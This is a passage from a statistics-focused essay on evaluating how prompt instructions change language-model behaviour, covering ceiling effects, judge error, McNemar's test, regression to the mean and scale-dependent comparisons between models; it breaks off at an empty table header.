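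An instruction about answer format had a more consistent effect. With the instruction, both models answered about 30% of the questions correctly on all 100 attempts. Without it, this share fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The interval for the difference between these drops is about −4 to 11 points, so the models may well have responded equally. Removing the instruction had no clear effect on either model when a simple majority of correct attempts was enough to pass a question. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without enabling the models to solve many more questions.

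### Searching for each model's best score

A fixed prompt may suit one model better than another, so some researchers try several prompts and compare each model's best result. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, testing four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 5,351 questions from seven benchmarks. They use "ceiling" for the best score a model reaches when the prompt is varied, which is different from a ceiling effect, where scores are close to the maximum on the scale.

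The baseline was the standard prompt from HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. The second prompt was a template that labels the inputs and outputs, and the third added a request to reason step by step before answering. Two other methods kept this request and searched for helpful examples, and one also searched for better instructions. The scores below are average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in percent.

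| Model | HELM prompt | Template | Template with reasoning | Best of all five | Effect of the request to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 | +4.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | +4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | +6.0 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.2 | −0.5 |

Aali and colleagues report that the best prompt scored about 5 points higher than the HELM prompt for the first three models and 2.3 points higher for o3 Mini. These gains are slightly overstated, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. They also combine the effects of the template and the request to reason. The last column of the table separates the two by comparing prompts that differ by only about 26 tokens (words or parts of words). In this comparison, the request to reason helped every model except o3 Mini, whose small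 improvement came from the template.

Differences in how models respond to a prompt can change a comparison between them. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% under the HELM prompt. With the best prompt for each, they were effectively tied, with Claude at 35.3% and o3 Mini at 34.7%. The original 13-point lead therefore reflected Claude's need for an instruction to reason, rather than a lasting difference in ability.

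### Why one model might respond more than another

If a difference between two models remains after the researcher has used the same client, a neutral control text and a sensible scale, it has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

**The behaviour is already trained in.** Developers may have already trained one of the models to do what the instruction asks. That model should then show the behaviour under the control prompt and gain little from the instruction, even when its score has plenty of room to rise. The o3 Mini results fit this well. OpenAI trained that model to reason before it answers, and asking it to do so raised its accuracy on MedCalc-Bench only from 33.4% to 34.2%. The same request raised Claude's accuracy from 20.6% to 35.3%, Gemini's from 17.0% to 26.3% and GPT-4o's from 15.7% to 26.6%. o3 Mini still got about two thirds of the questions wrong,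 so a ceiling effect does not explain its small gain.

But o3 Mini differs from the other three models in many ways besides its training to reason. A stronger test would give the same instruction to one model before and after training on the wanted behaviour. If this explanation is right, the instruction should improve results less after training. Aali and colleagues did not have such a pair of models, and they measured accuracy, so a test of this kind is still needed for honesty or sycophancy.

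**Models may differ in how much weight they give system prompts.** A model that gives them little weight should respond weakly even to unrelated instructions that are easy to check, such as a request to answer in exactly three sentences. It should respond more strongly if the same text appears in the user's message. Another test is to ask for the opposite behavior. If a model becomes far more flattering when its system prompt asks for flattery, it does follow system prompts, and its small gain from an honesty instruction needs another explanation.

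None of the comparisons above moved the same text between the system prompt and the user's message. The closest evidence comes from *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested 1,000 varied system prompts on three small open models with questions in five languages. The gaps in accuracy between languages depended strongly on the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed small for Gemma-3-12B whatever the prompt. A difference found across so many prompts is better evidence that models differ in general sensitivity than a difference found with one. However, Zhang and colleagues connect this difference to Llama's weaker command of languages other than English, which would not necessarily make Llama more responsive to an instruction in English. Won and colleagues found similar shifts in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which gives no sign that either model responds much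 more strongly to system prompts than the other.

**The model reasons before it answers.** Reasoning could weaken a prompt's effect, because the model works out its answer from the question. It could also strengthen the effect by letting the model recall the instruction and check its answer against it. Aali and colleagues argue for the first possibility. They say that changing the prompt cannot alter the probabilities of a model's answers by more than it alters the probabilities of its lines of reasoning. If the answer probabilities shift by less than half the gap between the two most likely answers, the most likely answer stays the same. They expect reasoning to widen this gap.

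The bound holds only if the prompt affects the answer entirely through the reasoning. Even then, an instruction to be honest may be intended to change the reasoning a great deal, in which case the bound is too loose to rule out a large effect. Their data also don't establish whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to the prompt. When the three models without built-in reasoning were asked to reason, searching for better examples and instructions moved their average scores by less than half a point. But without that request, replacing the HELM prompt with the template also moved the averages by only 0.3 to 1.4 points, so there was little sensitivity for reasoning to remove.

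The direct test of whether reasoning changes an intervention's effect is to run one model with reasoning on and off, with and without the intervention, and compare the gains in the two settings. Won and colleagues varied reasoning and the system prompt separately, but not in this combination. They found that with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 reasoned before only 17.6% of its answers to their Korean dilemmas, compared with 83.1% for Sonnet 5. When they translated the dilemmas into English, Opus's share rose to 78%. Because enabling reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will reason, experimenters need to record whether it did so for each response.

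**Two models can both act on an instruction but interpret it differently.** This would show up as a clear change in behaviour other than the intended one. Opus 4.5's response to the instruction in Szeider's follow-up may be an example. The instruction was about how to rate progress, and Opus stopped using the relief tool altogether. That was a sensible reaction to learning that the tool's claims were cosmetic, but Gemini and Grok did not react that way.

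Fukui's results are more ambiguous. In English, Llama used 2.41 times as much protective language when all the characters had the instruction. GPT-4o-mini used no more than before, but its index still improved. Fukui suggests that the models comply in different ways, but acknowledges that the cause is unclear. In Japanese, about 89% of Llama's protective statements appealed to group harmony, with or without the instruction, compared with 41% in English. This looks more like a habit of Llama's in Japanese than a misreading of the instruction. When Fukui added an instruction to address individuals by name, Llama's characters used names far more often, but 85.8% of their protective statements still appealed to group harmony, the behaviour the instruction was meant to correct.

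The language of the instruction could also matter. Fukui's paper states in one place that the safety instruction was in English in every simulation, and in another that it was translated. If it was in English, the Japanese simulations mixed two languages. Zhang and colleagues found that English system prompts did only slightly worse than prompts in the language of the question, so mixing languages probably would not by itself turn a helpful instruction into a harmful one.

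Rewording the instruction while keeping its meaning is a more general test. If one model responds more to the first wording and the other responds more to the second, the difference between them comes at least partly from how they process the text. The Wharton data show a small example with "Please" and "I order you", though it appears clearly at only one pass mark. A researcher who tests only one wording can't tell whether a model that doesn't follow the instruction would have followed a different version.

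## How a high baseline limits the measurable gain

An instruction can improve a model's behavior only a little if the model already behaves well most of the time. In the pilot, model Y gave 18 good responses out of 20 under the control prompt, so no instruction could have raised its score by more than 10 percentage points. The gap between the baseline and the highest possible score is called the headroom, and the loss of measurable gain when scores are near the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect.

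A high baseline can limit the measurable gain in at least four ways. In some cases the model has almost nothing left to gain, and in others its behaviour improves but the score barely changes.

### The scale ends

Suppose an instruction raises the log-odds of a good response by one unit, which multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A model with a 50% baseline would rise to 73%, a model at 90% to 96%, and a model at 98% to 99.3%. The gains are 23, 6 and 1.3 percentage points. For small effects, the gain is roughly the change in log-odds multiplied by p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the baseline. That product is 0.25 at a baseline of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.02 at 98%.

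Whether the high baseline is a problem depends on where the scenarios come from. If they are a fair sample of what users ask, a model at 98% gives two bad responses per 100, and the 1.3-point gain is the instruction's practical benefit. If the scenarios are easier than real use, the instruction might help users much more than the trial can show.

A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of a scale. In Szeider's experiment on self-reported strain, GPT-5.1 started so near the bottom that its average rating could fall by at most 1.08 points, while the other three models' ratings could fall by 3.0 to 3.7 points. GPT-5.1's drop was small in points, but it was 35% of the maximum possible, not far below the 39% to 49% for the others.

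### A coarse rubric gives full marks to different responses

A pass rate doesn't measure improvement in responses that already pass. Suppose a judge rates honesty from 0 to 10 and passes any response that scores at least 5. If a model's ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it passes 97.7% of the time. An instruction that raises the mean by a full point, to 9, raises the pass rate by less than two percentage points, to 99.6%.

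BottleneckBench's *One Line. A Measurable Mind-Shift* (2026) reports an informal experiment in which three models analysed 20 cases, such as computer outages and government audits, with and without an added question about what governs the situation "regardless of improvements elsewhere". A judge applied five pass-or-fail checks and gave four ratings from 0 to 2. Nearly every response passed all five checks under both prompts, so only the ratings could show a difference. Most of the improvement was in the rating for how well the response identified slow-changing causes.

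This is weak evidence that the question works. Each model analysed each case only once per prompt, one judge did all the scoring, and the page is inconsistent about the maximum score. But these limitations don't explain why the check results didn't change. Nearly every response passed the checks, so they couldn't detect an improvement. The ratings also had a ceiling, with GPT's average rising from the low sevens to just under the maximum of eight.

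### Judge error lowers the highest possible score

An imperfect judge fails some good responses and passes some bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected score as

(q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Here θ is the true share of good responses, q₁ is the share of good responses that the judge passes (its sensitivity), and q₀ is the share of bad responses that it fails (its specificity).

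If a judge passes 95% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, then q₁ is 0.95, q₀ is 0.90, and the expected score is 0.85θ + 0.10. A perfect model would score 95%, and a model that never gave a good response would score 10%. Every measured gain is 15% smaller than the true gain, so a true rise from 50% to 70% appears as a rise from 52.5% to 69.5%. The judge also makes the headroom near the top look larger than it is, because a model that scores 94% could gain only one point from perfect behaviour, rather than six.

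Judge error also affects which failures an instruction can repair. If this judge had scored the pilot, about half of Y's expected failures at a score of 90% would have been good responses that the judge wrongly failed. An instruction can't repair those by improving Y's behaviour, though they may pass by chance when the judge scores a new response.

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

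θ = (score + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The correction divides a gain by 0.85. This removes the shrinkage but widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it can't make a non-significant gain significant.

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label some of the same responses, and labelling is expensive. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, and a model with a raw score of 30%. They find that a 95% interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited judged responses. A high baseline requires more labelling because bad responses are rare. If a model behaves well 95% of the time, people would have to read about 1,000 responses to find 50 bad ones.

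A judge may make different errors on different models' responses, so error rates measured on one model's responses may not apply to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this using exam questions with known answers. It reports q₁ + q₀ − 1, the fraction of a true gain that appears in the judge's labels. When Gemma 4 31B judged biology answers, this fraction was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. If those error rates stayed the same under both prompts, a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 11 points for Qwen and 4 for Gemma 3. On the mathematics questions, the same judge's fractions for the two models were nearly equal (0.67 and 0.64), so the difference depends on the task as well as the models. These are small models answering exam questions, and the fractions could be quite different for honesty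 or sycophancy.

An instruction might also change the judge's error rates. Suppose it makes a model's bad responses sound more careful, so the judge passes 20% of them instead of 10%. A model that behaves well half the time would then appear to gain five points without giving any more good responses.

### Scenarios differ in difficulty

An average pass rate of 90% can describe very different sets of results. A model might have a 90% chance of passing every scenario, or it might almost always pass nine tenths of them and almost always fail the rest. If every scenario has a 90% pass rate, a rise of one unit in log-odds lifts the average by about six percentage points. If nine tenths of the scenarios have a pass rate of 99.9% and the rest 0.1%, the same rise lifts the average by less than a tenth of a point, because the easy scenarios have almost no room to improve and the model still fails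 the hard ones almost every time.

Two models with the same 90% baseline could show very different gains from an equally strong instruction, depending on whether the scenarios are similarly difficult for each model or a mix of easy and very hard ones. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, but running each scenario several times under the control prompt does. Difficulty is fairly uniform if the model passes most scenarios in about nine of ten attempts, and mixed if it passes most in all ten and a few in none.

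The calculation assumes that the instruction shifts every scenario by the same amount in log-odds. An instruction that targets the cause of the failures could do much better. For instance, a model might fail every scenario in which a user claims to be a doctor, and one sentence about unverified claims might fix them all.

### How many failures a significance test needs

When a trial runs the same scenarios under both prompts, the usual significance test for pass-or-fail results is McNemar's test. It uses only the scenarios whose result changes. A scenario is repaired if the model fails it under the control prompt and passes it with the instruction, and broken if the reverse happens. If the instruction has no effect, a changed scenario is equally likely to be repaired or broken, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In the exact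 two-sided version it is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]/2ⁿ,

where n is the number of changed scenarios, m is the smaller of the repaired and broken counts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the two counts are equal, p is 1.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 problems. A new method solves 8 problems that the old one got wrong and fails 1 that the old one got right. Both methods solve 7 of the remaining problems, and both fail the other 4. The gain is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points. Nine results changed, one of them for the worse, so p is 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or 0.039. The 11 problems on which the methods agree do not affect p.

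Matching the scenarios can make a test much more sensitive. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. In their example, two versions each answer about half the questions correctly and differ on about 10% of them. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would overstate the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

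The test also has a strict limit on how small p can be at high baselines, because an instruction can only repair scenarios that the model failed. The best possible result is to repair all n baseline failures and break nothing, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The table lists this value for different values of n, along with the value from the less strict mid-p test.

| Baseline failures, all repaired | Exact two-sided p | Mid-p |
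|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

No gain can be significant at the 5% level in the exact test if the baseline has five or fewer failures. A trial with 20 scenarios therefore needs a baseline of 70% or lower. With 100 scenarios the baseline can be as high as 94%, because the limit depends on the number of failures rather than their share. Six failures are enough only if the instruction repairs all of them and breaks nothing. If it breaks one scenario, it has to repair at least eight.

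In the pilot, Y had two failures under the control prompt, so even a perfect instruction would have given a p-value of 0.5. X had ten failures, enough for a significant result to be possible, but its score rose by only four responses. At best, four scenarios were repaired and none broken, which gives p = 0.125, so X's gain is not significant in this test.

The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often different versions of the test give a false alarm. Across 9,595 settings with no true difference, the exact test at the 5% level gave false alarms 2.0% of the time on average. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. With the mid-p test, an intervention that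 repairs five out of five failures and causes no new ones has a significant effect, so a trial with 20 scenarios can reach significance from a baseline of up to 75%.

The common large-sample version of the test is more lenient still. It compares (repaired − broken)²/(repaired + broken) with a chi-square distribution, so repairing even four failures out of four would be significant if nothing broke (p = 0.046). *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this version to compare prompts on 164 programming problems, with many more results than a pilot has. Fagerland and colleagues found that this version's false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of their settings, but never rose above 5.4%.

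Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which halves the p-value and so also needs only five failures. That suits their question, which is only whether a model got worse. A one-sided test is harder to justify for a prompt intervention that might backfire. Researchers should choose a one-sided or two-sided test before they see the results.

### Cooperation with and without one round of history

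Results in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) show how much a ceiling can distort a comparison between models. Two copies of the same model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, reasoning briefly before each move. The experimenters varied the record of past moves in the prompt, rather than an instruction, showing from 0 to 80 previous rounds, and ran each setting three times.

| Model | Cooperation, no history | Cooperation, one round shown | Gain (points) |
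|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7% | 100.0% | 97.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0% | 100.0% | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.2% | 100.0% | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 100.0% | 57.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 99.1% | 51.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 54.4% | 100.0% | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 100.0% | 18.3 |

Gemma's gain is more than five times Mistral's, but this difference barely indicates which model responds more strongly to history. All seven models finish at 99% or higher, so their gains differ mainly because their baselines do. Mistral might have gained much more if the scale did not stop at 100%.

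The zero-history baseline measures cooperation in a repeated game without memory, rather than in a one-shot game. A note to the table describes the zero-history rounds as "effectively independent one-shot games", and no round does affect the next. But the published prompt still describes a repeated game in which the model will keep meeting the same player, another round has a 99% chance of following, and the goal is to maximise long-run payoff.

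History can't explain the whole gain either. Liu and colleagues also report an average reward that gives more weight to earlier rounds. With one round of history, this average was exactly 200, the payoff for mutual cooperation in every round, for six of the seven models. These models must have cooperated in the opening round, before there was any history. In the published template, the opening prompt differs from a zero-history prompt only in the round number and in how many past rounds it says the model can see. Either that small change in wording had a very large effect, or the zero-history condition differed in some other way.

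Without reasoning, the same experiment had zero-history baselines between 87.0% and 100%, and the largest gain was 12.1 points. Gemma's baseline rose from 2.7% with reasoning to 99.9% without it, which cut its gain from 97.3 points to 0.1. Someone who saw only the results without reasoning might conclude that Gemma ignores history.

A ceiling does not explain every difference in the study. In a public goods game, where three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool, six of the seven models had baselines between 0% and 11%. With one round of history, Llama-3.3-70B rose from 2.9% to 100% and GPT-OSS-20B from 4.2% to 46.6%, while Gemma fell from 8.2% to zero. Because these three models had similar baselines, the gaps between their results reflect real differences in how they responded.

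### Ways to restore headroom

The most direct remedy for a high baseline is to use harder scenarios. If they bring the baseline down from 98% to 50%, an instruction that adds one unit of log-odds produces a gain of 23 percentage points instead of 1.3. Harder scenarios take time to write, and a set that suits one model may be so hard for another that it creates a floor effect. A gain measured on difficult cases will also usually overstate how many good responses the instruction would add in ordinary use.

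Removing easy scenarios makes a test more powerful only if the researcher uses the money saved to add scenarios whose results might change. Kübler and colleagues show that dropping questions on which two versions of a model agree leaves the ratio of the difference to its standard error unchanged. They still recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, because this saves money. In one case, they cut a benchmark almost in half and kept most of the questions whose results did change. The average score on the trimmed set no longer describes the model's general performance.

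Graded ratings can detect improvements above the pass mark, and researchers can apply them to existing transcripts without running the model again. However, the judge has to make finer distinctions, which people need to check, and it may reward a warmer or longer reply rather than a more honest one. A one-point rise is also harder to interpret than a fall in the number of bad responses, and the rating scale can have its own ceiling, as it did in BottleneckBench.

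In pairwise rating, the judge sees two responses to the same scenario, one with the instruction and one without, and chooses the better one. It can therefore separate responses that would each get full marks. If the instruction has no effect, the responses written with it should win about half of the comparisons. A win rate measures how often a response is better, not by how much, so a tiny improvement in every response could produce a win rate of 100%. Equal win rates for two models also do not imply equal improvements, because the judge compares each model's responses only with that model's own baseline. Judge error remains a problem, and Fiedler points out that the same formula applies to win rates. If the judge makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 66%.

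A rare failure is more likely to appear in a longer conversation, because the model has more chances to fail. Suppose a model behaves well in 98% of turns, the turns are independent, and a conversation passes only if every turn does. The model would pass about 82% of ten-turn conversations. An instruction that raises the rate per turn to 99.3% would raise this to about 93%, a gain of about 11 points. Averaging the scores of individual turns would show a gain of only 1.3 points.

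Real turns are rarely independent. A model that gives in to a user or holds firm early in a conversation may keep doing so. The simulated user also reacts to what the model says, so the conversations under the two prompts diverge and later turns no longer test the same situation. Longer conversations also cost more to run and judge.

A related option is to show the model more of the interaction's history without making the interaction longer. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, this separated some models that had looked alike. When the prompt showed one past round, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B both cooperated at least 99% of the time. When it showed 80, Mistral-7B cooperated 85.3% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B only 20.6%. The other five models stayed at 100%, so the ceiling remained for them.

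### Why retesting only the failures creates a false gain

An easy way to find harder scenarios is to run the control prompt once and keep only those that the model failed. If the researcher then uses those failures as the baseline, regression to the mean creates a false gain. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 200 scenarios. It will fail about 20 by chance. If the researcher runs those 20 again with an instruction that does nothing, the model will pass about 18. The score seems to have risen from 0% to 90%, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

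The size of the false gain depends on how consistent the failures are. Suppose instead that 160 of the scenarios have a 99% pass rate and the other 40 have a 54% pass rate, so the average is still 90%. The model will still fail about 20 scenarios, mostly from the group of 40, and will pass about 12 of them on a second attempt. The false gain disappears only if the model always fails the same scenarios.

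McNemar's test does not correct for selecting only scenarios that failed at baseline. These scenarios can change from failing to passing, but not from passing to failing. If an instruction has no effect but twelve of them pass on the retest by chance, the test still gives a p-value of 0.0005.

The solution is to discard the results used for selection and run the selected scenarios again under both prompts. In the uniform example, the new baseline would return to about 90%, which would show that the selection had not found harder scenarios. In the mixed example, it would be about 58%, so the selected set would be harder and the comparison would be fair. İşcan's experiment with code-writing models shows why the second control run matters. The 10 passes on 40 previously failed tasks would look like a gain of 25 points against a baseline of zero, but the placebo did slightly better.

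The same error can occur without deliberate selection. BottleneckBench reports that the cases with the lowest baseline scores improved most, and takes this as a sign that the added question helps where analysis is weakest. But it collected only one response per case and prompt, so some of those low scores were probably bad luck and would have risen on a second attempt with the original prompt.

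## Do models with high baselines respond less?

Several recent papers claim that prompts change strong models less than weak ones. *GraphInstruct* (2026), which tests how well 11 models generate graphs (networks of nodes and links), found that the choice between four prompting strategies mattered less for models with higher average scores. *PRIME* (2026) describes smaller relative improvements in models with higher baselines. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) goes further and argues that detailed, structured prompts can interfere with a strong model's reasoning.

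High baselines and high capability largely coincide on tests of accuracy, but not on every test, since a very capable model can still be sycophantic. Models with high baselines may really respond less to prompts, and so may more capable models. However, a plot of gain against baseline will usually slope downwards even if every model responds equally, because high baselines leave less room for improvement, some scales make gains from low baselines look larger, and the same random errors affect both axes.

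### Headroom and the choice of scale

Suppose an instruction removes half of every model's failures. A model with a baseline of 20% gains 40 percentage points, a model at 60% gains 20, and a model at 90% gains 5. Plotted against baseline, these gains lie on a straight line that slopes steeply downwards, although the instruction removed the same share of each model's failures.

Stroke researchers have a similar dispute, because patients with the lowest initial scores have the most points to regain. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that plotting recovery against headroom gives the same information as plotting the final score against the baseline, since the slopes of the two fitted lines always add to 1. If language models all finish near the same score, their gains must fall by about one point for each extra point of baseline. This happened in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma,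 where all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time after seeing one round of history.

*GraphInstruct* measures the spread of each model's scores across strategies instead of a gain, but a bounded scale limits spread as well as gains. On a scale from 0 to 1, four scores that average 0.5 can have a standard deviation as high as 0.5. If they average 0.95, it can't exceed 0.087. Random variation also shrinks near the top of the scale, so a pass rate of 95% varies less than half as much from run to run as one of 50%. *GraphInstruct* suggests that prompts affect strong models less because the quality of these models' output changes little with small changes in input. That may be right, but a smaller spread at higher averages isn't enough to show it.

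The *PRIME* results depend on how the researcher expresses the gain:

| Model | Baseline | Optimised prompt | Gain (points) | Gain relative to baseline | Failures removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 83.8% | 59.5 | 245% | 79% | 16.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 30.5% | 88.2% | 57.7 | 189% | 83% | 17.0 |

*PRIME* emphasises the relative gain, which makes Qwen look far more responsive than Gemma because dividing by the baseline favours the model that starts lower. In percentage points, the two models' gains are almost equal, and Gemma's are slightly larger on the last two scales. Odds ratios can also make the effect appear to grow with the baseline. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are both five points, but their odds ratios are 1.22 and 2.11.

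### Random error on both axes

Imagine a set of truly identical models and an instruction that does nothing. Each model's measured baseline is B = T + e, where T is the true score and e is random error. Its score with the instruction is A = T + f, where f is a new error of the same typical size. The gain is

A − B = f − e.

A positive error e therefore raises the measured baseline and lowers the measured gain by the same amount. A model that scores high by chance under the control prompt will seem to have a high baseline and to respond poorly to the instruction.

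Let σ² be the variance (the squared standard deviation) of each error. The baselines have variance σ² and the gains have variance 2σ². Their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is −σ². The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

−σ²/(σ × √2σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

The correlation of −0.71 here comes entirely from chance, although it would look like strong evidence that high-baseline models respond less. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, another paper on strokes, makes the same point. When two sets of scores are equally variable and unrelated, a researcher should test the correlation between baseline and change against −0.71 rather than zero.

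Real differences between models weaken this false correlation. If the models' true scores have variance τ² and the instruction still does nothing, the correlation is

−√((1 − ρ)/2), with ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here ρ is the reliability of the baseline, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models. The correlation is −0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and −0.22 when ρ is 0.9. With 20 independent responses per model, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 10 points. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation is about −0.5. With 500 responses per model, it is about −0.13.

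Only errors that differ between the two runs count towards σ². If both prompts use the same scenarios, an easy set raises both scores, so its effect on the gain largely cancels out, but random variation between responses remains.

Regression to the mean, which creates false gains when researchers retest only the failures, can also create false harm. Suppose ten models each have a true score of 80%, and each answers 20 scenarios. The highest of the ten baselines will be about 93% on average. If the researcher then adds an instruction that does nothing, the top-scoring model will appear to lose about 13 points on average. Researchers therefore need to measure the strongest model's baseline a second time before claiming that a prompt harms it.

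### How to correct for shared error

The simplest correction is to measure every baseline twice. One set of control responses gives the model's position on the horizontal axis, and a separate set gives the score to subtract. If their errors are e₁ and e₂, the gain is f − e₂, which shares no error with the plotted baseline T + e₁. A researcher with ten repeats per scenario can use five for each purpose. The remaining error in the plotted baseline still multiplies any real slope by ρ, which makes it look flatter.

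To test a claim about capability, it would be better to plot each model's gain against its score on an unrelated benchmark. That score shares no error with the gain, although headroom and scale can still distort the relationship if capable models also have high baselines.

Oldham's method, from medical statistics, needs no extra responses. It plots the gain against the average of the two scores, (A + B)/2, instead of the baseline. The covariance of the average and the gain is

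(Var(A) − Var(B))/2,

which is zero if the models' scores are equally spread out under both prompts. In the example with identical models, the expected correlation would be 0 instead of −0.71. The method tests whether the instruction pulled the models' scores together or pushed them apart, and *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* prefers to examine the ratio of the two variances directly.

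Oldham's method corrects for the error that baseline and change scores share, but it can still mislead in both directions. If an instruction helps some models more than others for reasons unrelated to their baselines, the final scores spread out and the method gives a spurious positive correlation. A ceiling, which the method does not correct for, squeezes the final scores together and produces a negative correlation.

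A joint model estimates the baselines and the effects together. In a simple version, the log-odds of a good response from model m to scenario s are

aₘ + bₘx + cₛ,

where x is 0 for the control prompt and 1 for the instruction. The model's true baseline is aₘ, its true response to the instruction is bₘ, and cₛ is how easy the scenario is. The analysis estimates the correlation between aₘ and bₘ across models while allowing for random error in the observed responses. This answers the question directly, but only on the log-odds scale, and it takes many models to estimate the correlation well.

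*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, a medical guide to the same problem, recommends a similar model when there are more than two rounds of measurements. With only two rounds, its simulations support Blomqvist's method, which needs an accurate estimate of the measurement error. In the notation used here, the corrected slope is

(observed slope + 1 − ρ)/ρ.

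If gains fall by 0.5 points for each extra point of baseline and the baseline scores have a reliability of 0.6, the slope corrected for measurement error is only −0.17. Researchers can estimate the reliability by repeating the control prompt.

### Differences that a change of scale can remove

Even after correcting for random error, we still have to choose a scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained when this choice matters, using an imaginary memory experiment in which recall fell more over time in one condition than in another. Whether people forgot faster in that condition depends on how recall relates to the amount of information left in memory, and that relationship may not be a straight line. Loftus drew four possible relationships, in all of which more information meant better recall. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of them, equally fast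 in both conditions under the third, and slower in that condition under the fourth.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example from driving. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h. This difference disappears if the changes are measured in speed instead of time. They call a difference between effects removable if it disappears under some change of scale that keeps all the scores in the same order.

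A difference between two models' gains is not removable if the prompt raises one model's score and lowers the other's. It is also not removable if one model starts below the other and finishes above it, because its rise then includes the other's entire rise and is larger on any scale. In Aali and colleagues' test of medical calculations, asking the models to reason raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 20.6% to 35.3% and o3 Mini from 33.4% to 34.2%. Claude's larger gain can't be an effect of the scale, although these scores have sampling error. In the pilot, Y scored higher than X under both prompts, so the difference between their gains is removable.

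These rules apply to the scores that the researcher compares. With graded ratings, the researcher could also transform the individual ratings before averaging them, which can change the order of the averages.

Many trials find that a prompt helps one model and has no significant effect on another. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this pattern "borderline nonremovable". The pattern would remain under any change of scale only if the second effect were exactly zero, and a non-significant test does not show that it is. They warn especially about conditions that are too easy or too hard, because tests near a ceiling or floor have very little power.

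Removable differences are common. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, and only four were nonremovable. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give a similar warning about yes-or-no outcomes and scales with floors and ceilings. Most prompt trials use one or the other.

A difference that disappears on another scale can still matter to a developer who only needs to know how many good responses an instruction will add. The choice of scale becomes a problem when a researcher treats the smaller gain as a sign that the model resists instructions. This problem affects the argument in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* less, because if the same structured prompt really helps GPT-4o and harms GPT-5, the difference exists on every scale.

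With three or more models, the pattern of gains provides another check. *The geometry of G × E* (2026), a genetics paper, proves that if an effect is equal on one scale, switching to a scale that curves upwards throughout can only create interactions in one direction. The same is true of a scale that flattens throughout, as percentages do relative to log-odds above 50%. If several models start above 50% and a prompt raises their log-odds equally, their gains in percentage points should shrink steadily as the baseline rises. Gains that fall and then rise again need another explanation, which may be chance.

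### Reworking a three-model comparison

Shimo informally tested a contemplative prompt and concluded that the smarter the model, the weaker the prompt's effect. With only one run per model, the results are not real evidence about the models, as Shimo partly acknowledges, but they show how an apparent trend can turn out to be unsupported when these ideas are applied.

| Model | Cooperation, all six opponents | Gain (points) | Odds ratio | Cooperation, three opponents | Gain (points) | Odds ratio |
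|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
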